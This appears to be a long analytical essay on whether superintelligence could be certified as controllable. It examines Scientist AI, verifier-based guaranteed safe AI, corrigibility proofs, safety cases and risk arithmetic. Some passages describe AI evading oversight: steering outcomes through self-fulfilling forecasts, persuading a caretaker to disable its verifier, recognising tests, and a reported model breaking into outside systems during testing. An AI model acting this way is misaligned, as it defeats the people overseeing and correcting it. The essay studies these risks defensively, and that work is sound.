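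The 2026 paper gives a simplified example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Any published forecast that puts the chance of "up" between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A predictor that secretly favoured the number 10 could forecast 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and the number would drift towards 10 while every forecast was correct. Bengio and colleagues show that a consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because any push on one side of zero must have a mirror image on the other. It could still push the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. Real choices rarely have such neat symmetries. A bank's failure, for example, is not the mirror image of its survival.

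Their main answer is to have a separate program, instead of the predictor, choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. People could read and audit this program, and it would follow stated rules, such as preferring the less harmful forecast. Bengio and colleagues also suggested in 2025 that the system could predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist. That would remove the feedback, but a depositor wants to know what will happen in this world. The separate program seems the better solution, though whoever writes its rules would have a lot of power.

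### Turning a tool into an agent

Anyone who can use a good question-answerer can make an agent out of it with a short program:

```
repeat until the goal is reached:
    ask which action is most likely to achieve the goal
    carry out that action
    include the result in the next question
```

The question-answerer still has no goal, but the program as a whole does, so the argument from the gap in intelligence applies fully to it. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent this use. Their proof does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor, and LawZero says it is now researching such agents. A guardrail inside the loop could block harmful actions, but someone who stole a copy of the system could leave it out. A certifier would therefore have to examine the company's security as well as its predictor.

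The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people will have strong reasons to turn tools into agents. He argued that agents are worth more because they don't have to wait for a person. A trading firm that had people approve every purchase would lose money to one whose programs traded by themselves. He also argued that agents can become more intelligent, since they can choose what data to learn from, what experiments to run and how to spend their computing time. The market has since moved as he expected, and by 2025 the leading AI companies were concentrating on general agents, according to Bengio and colleagues.

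The 2026 paper replies that a system can search databases, run code and gather information while its predictor remains non-agentic. Auditable code would direct the work, and any trained component that selected tools would have better predictions as its only measure of success. This answers part of Branwen's second point, because the system would still get much of what an agent gains by choosing its own data. But the paper also says its argument no longer applies if developers train the predictor on the results of its own actions. If that kind of training produces the most capable systems, Scientist AI will fall behind the agents it is supposed to monitor.

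Branwen's economic point shows what companies will do if the law allows it, but a law could permit superintelligent question-answerers while forbidding superintelligent agents. Even so, the Statement's condition is consensus that development "will be done" safely. A certifier who expected companies to turn an approved question-answerer into an agent within months would have good reason to refuse.

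### Which systems could meet the condition

Suppose that nobody can ever control a superintelligent agent. Protein-structure predictors and theorem provers would be unaffected, because the ban does not cover them. A superintelligent research agent could never meet the consensus condition. A superintelligent question-answerer might, if its developers could do four things:

- show that training had given it no hidden goals;
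- freeze it, and seek approval again for each new version;
- make sure that nobody ran its programs until a conservative checker had approved them;
- stop other people from copying it or building agents with it.

People could switch off and correct such a system without resistance, which is what "controllably" most plausibly requires. If the word means that people must direct the system's decisions, the question-answerer could still qualify, as long as people judged its answers for themselves rather than simply obeying them.

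The first requirement is the most difficult, because behavioural tests can't establish it and nobody yet has another reliable way. None of the impossibility arguments shows that this gap in knowledge will last. The uncontrollability claim covers every superintelligent system, so a single superintelligent question-answerer that met all four requirements would refute it. The ban could then end for question-answerers and remain in force for agents, but only if the law implementing the Statement allowed it to be lifted for one kind of system at a time.

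## Examining a constructive safety proposal

Scientist AI is one of several constructive proposals, which are designs with a stated safety guarantee. If one of them worked for a superintelligence, the uncontrollability claim would be false. But a guarantee can be mathematically correct and still leave out most of the harms people fear, so a certifier has to work out exactly what it covers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

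Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most general proposal of this kind. Bengio and Russell, who both signed the Statement, are among the co-authors, and so is Max Tegmark, who heads the institute that organised it. Their design surrounds an AI system with three other parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
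- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

No output reaches the world until the verifier approves it. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee comes from the parts around it.

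Like the conservative checker in Linux, this avoids undecidability because the verifier can reject anything it cannot prove. Developers can also design systems so that proofs are easier to find. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proof-carrying code to an AI's actions by requiring the AI to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check such proofs.

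Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that their approach is the only one that guarantees safe, controlled AI of human-level generality. This claim covers every possible design, so a certifier should be as sceptical of it as of the claim that no design can work.

### What the bound depends on

Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of breaking the specification is at most one in a billion, provided that the world model is right. The certifier also needs to know how likely the model is to be wrong, because:

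chance of breaking the specification ≤ chance that the model is wrong + chance of breaking it if the model is right

If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, the real limit on the chance of violating the specification is about 1%. Improving the proof's limit from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. The 1% is a limit on the chance of harm only if the specification forbids every serious harm.

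The definition of guaranteed safe AI also includes even weaker guarantees, based on estimates that would become correct if the computer ran forever. After a week, such an estimate could still be far too low, and nobody would know by how much. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the range of possible cases it has not yet covered.

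### A water tank with a proof

A small example shows how well this can work. Suppose that a clinic has a 100-litre water tank, and once a minute an AI chooses how much to pump in, from 0 to 10 litres. People draw out anything from 0 to 6 litres a minute. The world model is one line:

new level = old level + water pumped in − water drawn out

The specification requires that the tank never overflow or run dry. The verifier allows the AI's choice only if the level at the next check is certain to be between 10 and 100 litres, however much people draw. At 95 litres, for example, it allows the AI to add 5 litres but not 6, because people might not draw any water. When the verifier rejects the AI's choice, a backup controller pumps nothing if the tank is more than half full, and 10 litres otherwise.

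The proof takes three steps. Assume that the level is between 10 and 100 litres now.

1. If the verifier allows the AI's choice, the next level is also in that range, because the verifier has just checked this.
2. If the backup acts when the level is above 50, the level cannot rise and falls by at most 6, so it ends between 44 and 100.
3. If the backup acts when the level is 50 or below, the level rises by between 4 and 10, so it ends between 14 and 60.

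So if the level starts in the range, it is in the range at every check. Between checks people draw at most 6 litres, so the tank never holds less than 4. The proof does not depend on how the AI makes its choices, so it would hold even for a superintelligence trying to flood the building, as long as the pump was the only thing it could affect.

The proof assumes that the model is right, and a burst pipe or a stuck sensor would make it wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per minute, this lower bound is 99.9% for a day, 59% for a year and about half a percent for ten years. To reach 99% for a year, the clinic would need a model whose chance of being wrong was below about one in 52 million per minute. The tank would probably be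 safer than these figures suggest, since a wrong model doesn't always cause a flood, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

Engineers can protect a tank cheaply with a second sensor, an overflow pipe, and an alarm that sounds if the readings don't match the model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend similar monitoring for AI, with a backup system that takes over when the model seems to be wrong.

### Why the same proof fails for an adviser

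If a superintelligent adviser that answers any question replaced the pump controller, the first step to fail would be the one that deals with people. The tank's model allows for every draw between 0 and 6 litres, so nobody has to predict how thirsty the patients will be. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of human behaviour more generally, instead of predicting it, because they doubt that anyone could build a model of it that was both readable and highly accurate.

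But the patients can affect the tank in only one way and within a known range, whereas a reader can respond to advice by doing anything. If the model allows every possible response, it includes someone who reads "go for a walk" and walks into traffic, so the verifier has to reject even that advice. If the model leaves out unlikely responses, someone has to estimate how unlikely they are, and a persuasive adviser could change the odds.

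The specification also becomes much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a difficult case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They tentatively define an action as harmful to someone if it leaves them below some default level of wellbeing and another action would have left them better off. Suppose a patient would live for one more year untreated, five on a cheap drug and six on an expensive one, and the adviser recommends the cheap drug. Under this definition, the advice is harmful if the default is the best available care, but not if the default is no treatment. Dalrymple and colleagues call putting their definition into a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

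A developer could use something measurable as a stand-in for harm, such as hospital admissions. But an adviser that searched hard for ways to reduce admissions might find that it could talk sick people out of going to hospital. The more capable the system, the more likely it is to find cases where the stand-in falls but harm does not.

The adviser has no equivalent of the backup controller either. It could say nothing when the verifier rejects an answer, but silence may be the worst response to someone describing symptoms of a heart attack. The effects of advice about a career or a tax reform could also take decades to appear, whereas the effects of a pump's action are clear within a minute.

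Nobody has repaired these steps, though none fails because of undecidability or is provably impossible to repair. A better verifier would not help, because it can check a proof only against the model and specification that people give it.

### Proving that people can correct the system

A developer might avoid having to define harm by proving that people can always stop and correct the system, which is what "controllably" most plausibly means. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch within their reach, tell the truth, limit side effects and, last, do its actual task. Nayebi weights the goals so that success at a lower one can never make up for failure at a higher one. For instance, if the task can earn at most 1 point and resisting shutdown loses 100, the agent never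 gains by resisting.

Nayebi proves that an agent with exactly these goals is corrigible in a simple model with one decision about shutdown. For longer tasks, he proves an upper limit on the chance of a violation, allowing for small errors in how the agent has learned its goals and in how it plans. The limit is useful only if those errors are small, even in situations that never came up in training. Nobody can yet confirm that for a large trained system, so the problem remains, but in a form that engineers can work on.

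He also proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has altered will ever violate corrigibility. He avoids this problem by asking only whether the agent will do so within a limited number of steps. A certifier who relied on such a result would have to renew the approval before the steps ran out.

An earlier proof has a similar but explicit condition. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer that removes an advanced agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". Holtman warns that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer. Thieves, rival states and other AI systems could all be such forces, so a certifier would have to decide whether the real world counts as non-hostile.

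### Whether the verified part is the part that acts

A proof about a program assumes that the computer runs the program correctly. On some memory chips, a program that reads one row of memory many times in quick succession can change data in neighboring rows that it has no permission to access. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

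Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy is to extend the proofs to hardware, using sensors, memory and processors that each come with a proof and a way to reveal tampering. Engineers could then combine these components into larger systems and prove properties of the whole. This would help, but proofs about hardware depend on a model of physics and of how the factory made the chips, so someone would still have to inspect the real chips.

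A system may also be able to bypass the verifier. If the clinic's AI could send messages as well as run the pump, it might persuade a caretaker to switch the verifier off. The building would then flood even though the proof about the pump was still correct. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that an AI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions in the world, but printing a sentence that somebody reads counts as an action in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to include every future effect that bears on the specification, which is probably the hardest of their requirements to meet for a superintelligence.

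The certifier must also check that the proof applies to the system on offer, because a company could prove version 4 safe and then run version 5. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on such proofs, Ammann points out that an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question.

### The dispute about modelling the world

Critics of formal verification for AI safety say that its supporters mistake proofs about symbols for proofs about the world. They point to two limits that engineers have known about for decades. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules, like those of chess, that a verifier could use. Even if they did, the critics argue, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about a real place with people in it.

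Machines that make DNA to order show where the two sides differ. Dalrymple and colleagues list, as an achievable early goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If that means refusing every sequence on a list, the proof is about the machine's software and looks feasible. Proving that a new sequence is harmless to people is harder because it requires knowing what the sequence does inside a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic. Both sides can therefore accept a guarantee that the machine will refuse listed sequences, but a superintelligence that designs new molecules would require a guarantee that those molecules are harmless.

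Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee gets weaker where knowledge is poor. This is right, but for open-ended advice the guarantee may become too weak to be useful.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. But causing harm takes less knowledge than ruling it out. A burglar needs to find only one unlocked window, while the owner has to know about all of them. The AI's own knowledge could also be in a form that nobody else can read.

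Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models. But they also infer that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. Anyone who accepts this and agrees with the critics that the world can't be modelled that well has an argument that some superintelligent systems are uncontrollable.

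Some supporters go further and argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safe system must have a proof of its safety. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every structure that fits the axioms, and a system could be safe in the actual world without being safe in all of those structures.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) is a milder critic. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports formal verification as part of a mix of methods but says many papers substantially over-claim. Tegmark and Omohundro expect progress in automated theorem proving to make provably safe systems increasingly routine to build. Easier proofs would help with the verifier much more than with the model and the specification.

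### What Safeguarded AI has achieved

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ARIA has run since mid-2024. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would check other systems' outputs before they reached, for example, an electricity network. The aim was to persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

The programme has since dropped most of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. David Dalrymple, then its director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect ordinary commercial models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon, and that the programme would more likely than not have picked no winner. Ammann, his successor, moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs,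 and thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme also dropped its planned second round of work on physical systems such as energy grids. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this was because the plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and they did. That reason should interest a certifier, because a gatekeeper offers no protection from a system that people can use without it.

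The remaining work is more modest. ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying mathematics, and in 2026 it put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann's plan cites an American programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can protect software when people can specify exactly what it should do.

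By December 2026 ARIA had not announced a finished system with the kind of guarantee it first planned, and the programme ends in 2027. ARIA changed the plan and abandoned the main test before running it, so a certifier can't cite the programme as evidence that gatekeepers work or that they cannot.

Ammann also notes that as machines take over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. In the programme's call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026) describes formal methods as producing proof that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification". Such a proof may be all anyone wants for a firewall, but it doesn't show whether the specification for a superintelligence is any good.

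### Safety cases

Many dangerous industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Most dangerous industries don't try to prove that nothing will go wrong.

A safety case for the water tank might claim that it will flood the clinic less than once in a thousand years. The proof about the pump would be one piece of evidence. Records might also show that the sensor fails badly enough to matter about once in 20 years, and that inspectors find the overflow pipe blocked one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in 2,000 years. A regulator could then challenge each step, for instance by asking whether a hard frost might break the sensor and block the pipe on the same night.

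A safety case suits a certifier who tolerates some risk, and it can use evidence that no proof could include. But a persuasive argument may be wrong, and a safety case for a superintelligence would rest partly on tests, which the system might recognise as tests. Proof and argument overlap somewhat. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves ask developers for a safety case, but want it to contain defensible numbers.

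In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training, the training of the most capable new models. The month before, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that the company was tightening controls on its research systems after an unreleased model got into outside systems during an internal test. The article also reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

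An argument made before training begins can't draw on tests of the finished model. It has to rest on other things, such as how well the laboratory can contain a model that turns out more capable than expected, and who can halt the run. A good argument would help to show that people can stop the development, but not that they will be able to shut down and correct the resulting system, so the certifier would need a second argument before anyone used it. Both arguments would need a definition of "acceptably safe", which the Statement doesn't supply.

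### What to ask for in writing

Developers who offer either a proof or a safety case should answer these questions in writing before a certifier relies on it:

1. Which outcomes does the guarantee rule out, and which serious harms does it not mention?
2. What is the highest chance of failure, over how many years and how many copies, once you include the chance that the world model is wrong?
3. What does the guarantee assume about how people will behave, including people whom the system is trying to persuade?
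4. By what routes could the system affect the world without passing through the verifier?
5. What happens when the verifier refuses an output, and who has shown that this fallback is safe?
6. How can an outsider confirm that the system now running, on its actual hardware, is the one the proof describes?
7. Which tasks can the system still do once the verifier has refused everything it cannot prove, and do they amount to superintelligence?
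8. What observation would lead you to withdraw the guarantee, and who would be looking for it?

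## Weighing an impossibility argument against a safety proposal

Suppose a developer offers a proof that its system is safe, and a critic offers a proof that no such system can be safe. If both proofs concern the same claim, at least one is wrong. But often the two sides have proved different things. A certifier should write down exactly what each has shown, then look for the premise they disagree on.

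### Finding the disputed premise

The theorem that harm is undecidable rules out only a checker that accepts every harmless program and refuses every harmful one. The conservative checker in Linux is consistent with the theorem because it refuses some harmless programs. It is still unknown whether a superintelligence worth having could pass such a checker.

Yampolskiy quotes good advice from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. If someone proves that no method of a certain kind can solve a problem, people should look carefully at other kinds. Lipton complains that impossibility proofs often rely on anecdotes or personal experience to show that they cover every possible approach.

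Some arguments do conflict. A critic might argue that people could never hold an unwilling superintelligence, while a developer of guaranteed safe AI has a proof that its system can do no harm because a verifier checks every output. They probably disagree about the proof's premise that the system can affect the world only through the verifier. Testers can look for other routes, such as a caretaker whom the system could persuade to switch the verifier off. This is a much smaller question than whether anyone can control superintelligence, but testers may not be able to settle it, and the certifier then has to decide without knowing which argument is right.

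### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety argument may put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but that figure holds only if the argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its steps are correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a formula that allows for mistakes:

chance of failure = (chance of failure if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance of failure if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

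In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Serious flaws are probably more common than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives may depend on the right one.

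Physicists made a mistake of this kind about a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it could produce a hypothetical substance that would convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars. The argument had about 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, the risk came out below one in a trillion per year. The collider was apparently safe even though the argument was flawed, so the formula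 needs a separate figure for the chance of failure when the argument is flawed.

*Probing the Improbable* divides mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

Judges face the same difficulty when asked to stop an experiment. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A court cannot take such a number at face value, because no human argument is that reliable.

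The formula also lowers estimates close to certainty. The article in Scientific American treats uncontrollability as settled, which means a 100% chance that people would lose control. If there were a 30% chance that the argument behind it was flawed, and a 20% chance of losing control even if the argument was flawed, the total chance of losing control would be 76%. That is still alarming, but evidence could change people's minds.

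### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Developers claim that their system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically over its lifetime. The certifier thinks there is a 99% chance that the theory behind their argument is good enough, a 96% chance that the model is too, and almost no chance of a mistake in the calculation. Multiplying the chances that each part is right gives about a 95% chance that the argument is sound. The certifier puts the chance of catastrophic failure at 20% if the argument is flawed.

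(0.000001 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.01

The total is about 1%, or 10,000 times what the developers claimed, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

Suppose a critic then presents an impossibility argument. The certifier thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it is valid but only a 0.1 chance that it covers this system, so the chance of both is 0.09. If both are true, the developers' argument cannot be sound. The chance that their argument is sound therefore falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.91 = 0.8645, and the chance that it is flawed rises to 0.1355.

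(0.000001 × 0.8645) + (0.2 × 0.1355) ≈ 0.027

The total is now about 2.7%. (If the certifier had already allowed for impossibility arguments in the original 0.95, this would count them twice.)

To find out which input matters most, we can make each one ten times smaller in turn and leave the others alone.

| Input | Original figure | Ten times smaller | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if the developers' argument is sound | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 2.7% |
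| Chance that their argument is flawed for reasons of its own | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.9% |
| Chance that the impossibility argument covers the system | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.2% |
| Chance of failure if their argument is flawed | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.27% |

The result depends most on the chance of failure if the developers are wrong, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. The developers' own figure probably took them the most work, but it has almost no effect on the result.

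The danger from AI is uncertain, and people's general estimates of it vary widely. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the podcast host Liron Shapira asked both debaters how likely doom was. Ball put the chance that AI would take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI had nothing like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. None of these is quite the figure the certifier needs, which is for a system whose developers had a careful safety argument with a mistake in it. But replacing the example's 20% with 0.01% gives a total of about one in 70,000, while replacing it with 90% gives about one in eight.

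The right figure also depends on what the impossibility argument shows. If it shows only that nobody can prove the system safe, the system may be no more dangerous than it was before. If it shows that people will certainly lose control, and the certifier counts that as failure, the chance of failure in that case is 1, not 0.2, and the total is about 10%.

### Evidence that would change the estimates

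To reduce the chance of failure when the safety argument is wrong, developers need protection that doesn't depend on the argument. The clinic's water tank has an overflow pipe in case the proof about the pump is mistaken. Developers could limit what an AI system can reach, make sure people would notice early failures, and show in drills that they can switch it off.

A second, independent argument also helps. The safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would decay. If they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and natural collisions, which have done no visible harm, would then show that the collider's black holes were harmless too. If that was also wrong, the survival of certain dense stars showed that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter. In the worked example, two independent safety arguments, each with a 5% chance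 of being flawed, would both be flawed only 0.25% of the time. But an impossibility argument that covered the system would defeat both, so the total would fall only from 2.7% to about 1.8%. Reducing it much further would require finding out whether the impossibility argument covers the system. The five questions can help with that, especially the one about whether the argument's premises are true of the system on offer.

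The invented 0.95 may be too high. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident that all seven held, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each, which they expected to be very difficult to achieve. With 95% confidence in each, their confidence that all seven held would be about 70%.

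They recommend bringing in outsiders to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest that one team estimate the risk objectively while another tries to show that it is real, and that the two take turns criticising each other. Barrett and colleagues also tried using AI models in place of a panel of experts to estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but repeating them would also repeat any mistake that all the models share. A certifier should be especially wary of this method when the question is whether AI can be trusted.

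### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the control problem is solvable, and would ideally like them to produce a working method. SciTechDaily's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), a publisher's article about his book, concludes that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. In Seoul in 2026, Yampolskiy said developers must prove their product meets safety guarantees "under all circumstances", according to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026).

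A lack of proof may be a good reason to forbid a system, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy writes that the only way to definitively disprove his findings is to prove mathematically that AI safety is at least theoretically possible. But he claims that no safe design exists, so he has a burden of proof too.

One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met criteria like the Statement's. Fire and phones didn't, but Tegmark cites medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors as better precedents. He says a company must calculate that a reactor's risk of meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

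Ball replied that regulators don't generally ask companies to prove a negative. Aviation regulators, for example, don't ask for proof that a plane will never crash, but they require its parts to meet technical standards. Tegmark agreed, and said that companies should have to show how often failures would happen. These precedents support requiring a numerical limit on risk before construction starts, but not proof that covers all circumstances.

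Ball also argued that the only way to find out whether a superintelligence is safe is to build at least large parts of it and study them in a restricted setting. He said that if the law allowed only one approved group to do this, that group would have a dangerous monopoly. He prefers to let people gain experience with a technology, deal with harm through the courts, and write standards later.

Tegmark accepts that this worked for cars but argues that it fails for technologies like the hydrogen bomb, where one mistake is too many. Ball concedes that lawsuits are a poor remedy when the damage exceeds what a company could pay. Ball is right that evidence has to come from something people have built, but much of it could come from verifiers, guardrails and weaker systems. It is unclear how much of that evidence would apply to a superintelligence. Reactor designers can use the failure records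 of pumps and valves in older plants, but a superintelligence may behave in ways that no weaker system could.

The burden of proof matters a great deal at the moment because developers cannot show convincingly that the risk is low, and critics cannot show that it is high. Both lack the evidence because, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, researchers have no agreed way to test whether AI systems will try to weaken or take away human control as they become more capable. The Statement puts the burden on developers by keeping the ban until there is consensus. A certifier still has to decide how strong their evidence must be, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

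### The costs of the two mistakes

A certifier could lift the ban for a system that then fails, or keep it for one that would have been safe. Yampolskiy considers the first mistake much worse because people can always resume development later, but there is "no undo button for superintelligence". He is right that a refusal is easier to reverse, but some of its effects are permanent, such as the deaths of people waiting for a cure.

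Ord and colleagues measure risks in expected deaths, the number of people an event would kill multiplied by the chance of the event. If a failure killed all 8 billion people alive, a 2.7% chance of failure would mean about 217 million expected deaths, compared with 8,000 at the developers' figure of one in a million.

To compare this with the harm of waiting, suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent a tenth (also an invented figure) of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. A ten-year wait would then mean 60 million lives lost. If research during those years reduced the chance of failure from 2.7% to 0.3%, waiting would save about 192 million expected lives and be well worth it. If research reduced the chance only to 2.6%, waiting would save 8 million expected lives, far fewer than the 60 million lost.

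The case for waiting therefore depends on how large the risk is now and how much people would learn by waiting. If an impossibility argument is right about the system, further research won't make it safe, and people must choose between accepting the risk and never building it. Either choice could be a mistake, and counting future generations makes both mistakes worse, because forgoing the system could mean losing benefits that would last for centuries, while building it could lead to extinction and prevent the births of everyone who might otherwise have lived.

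A wrong refusal would deprive people only of benefits they could not get from AI that the ban allows. Yampolskiy and Tegmark both expect narrow tools to provide many of the benefits, and both cite protein folding. Ball worries that a legal definition of superintelligence would also cover useful systems, such as one that had largely solved mathematics and was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. If he is right, people would lose much more.

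It could also leave other people to build superintelligence less carefully. In that case, the certifier should compare the risk of approving the system with the risk from a rival's system, which isn't zero. Tegmark thinks the Chinese government would stop its companies from building anything that might overthrow it, but a certifier would need better evidence than one person's expectation.

People can describe how a superintelligence might destroy the world, so that danger isn't cancelled out by the chance that refusing to build one might lead to extinction in some way nobody has thought of. Ord and colleagues accept that unknown dangers cancel out when someone drops a pencil, since nobody can describe how either dropping it or holding on to it would destroy the world. To balance the danger from a superintelligence, someone would need to identify a similarly specific danger that only a superintelligence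 could prevent. A large asteroid is one candidate, but experts put the chance of an impact at about one in a billion per year. An engineered pandemic is more likely, though it isn't clear that stopping one would take a superintelligence.

### What the certifier should publish

Other people should be able to redo the certifier's reasoning with their own figures. For the invented example, a published decision might include:

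- **The reading used.** "Controllably" means that people can shut down and correct the finished system. Failure means an extinction-level catastrophe at any time during the system's life, counting every copy.
- **The premise in dispute.** The developers assume that the system can affect the world only through the verifier. Critics say that it could persuade staff to bypass it.
- **The estimates.** The chance that the safety argument is flawed is between 5% and 20%, and the chance of failure if it is flawed is between 1% and 50%. The total is therefore between about 0.05% and 10%. The highest acceptable total is 0.01%, so the certifier refuses.
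- **What would change them.** If independent testers found a way round the verifier, the certifier would raise the first estimate. If a separate safeguard continued to work in trials with the verifier switched off, the certifier would lower the second.

A range reflects the uncertainty here better than a single number, and it can still be enough for a decision. If the highest acceptable total were 1%, this range would not be enough, and the certifier would have to explain how it chose. The certifier should also define failure before making any estimates. Ball fears that a regulator set up to prevent catastrophe would end up blocking systems because they might eliminate jobs, and a published definition would make that easier to notice.

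Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because outsiders can't judge the quality of an investigation from its verdict alone. Publishing would also bring in scientists who have less to gain from faster development than company employees do. Some evidence would have to stay private to protect trade secrets. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. A certifier that withholds evidence can still say which estimate the evidence affected and by how much.

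## Recognising when a conditional ban has become permanent

A certifier might refuse every application for fifty years. The Statement has no rule for deciding whether it would then still be worth waiting for the science or whether the ban would have become permanent.

### Why scientists might never agree that it is safe

The consensus condition could stay unmet forever for any of three reasons:

- Nobody can control a superintelligence.
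- Somebody could control one, but nobody can show it.
- Somebody could show it, but the ban forbids the necessary experiments.

For years these cases would look the same from outside. Developers would apply, the certifier would refuse, and scientists would go on disagreeing. On 30 November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a letter about current safety techniques. The institute found "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It could have written the same thing in any of the three cases, or if researchers only needed another ten years.

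If control is impossible, control methods should keep failing, and the failures should have something in common, just as every perpetual-motion machine ran down. Researchers might find that each repair caused a new fault. They might also find the problem in weaker systems and see it worsen as the systems became more capable. Eventually someone might prove that the pattern must occur, using premises that are true of real systems.

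If control is possible but nobody can show it, some methods would pass every test, and scientists would disagree about what the tests proved. The simulated agent that always avoids lava is an example, because tests with the guardrails in view don't distinguish it from the risky agent.

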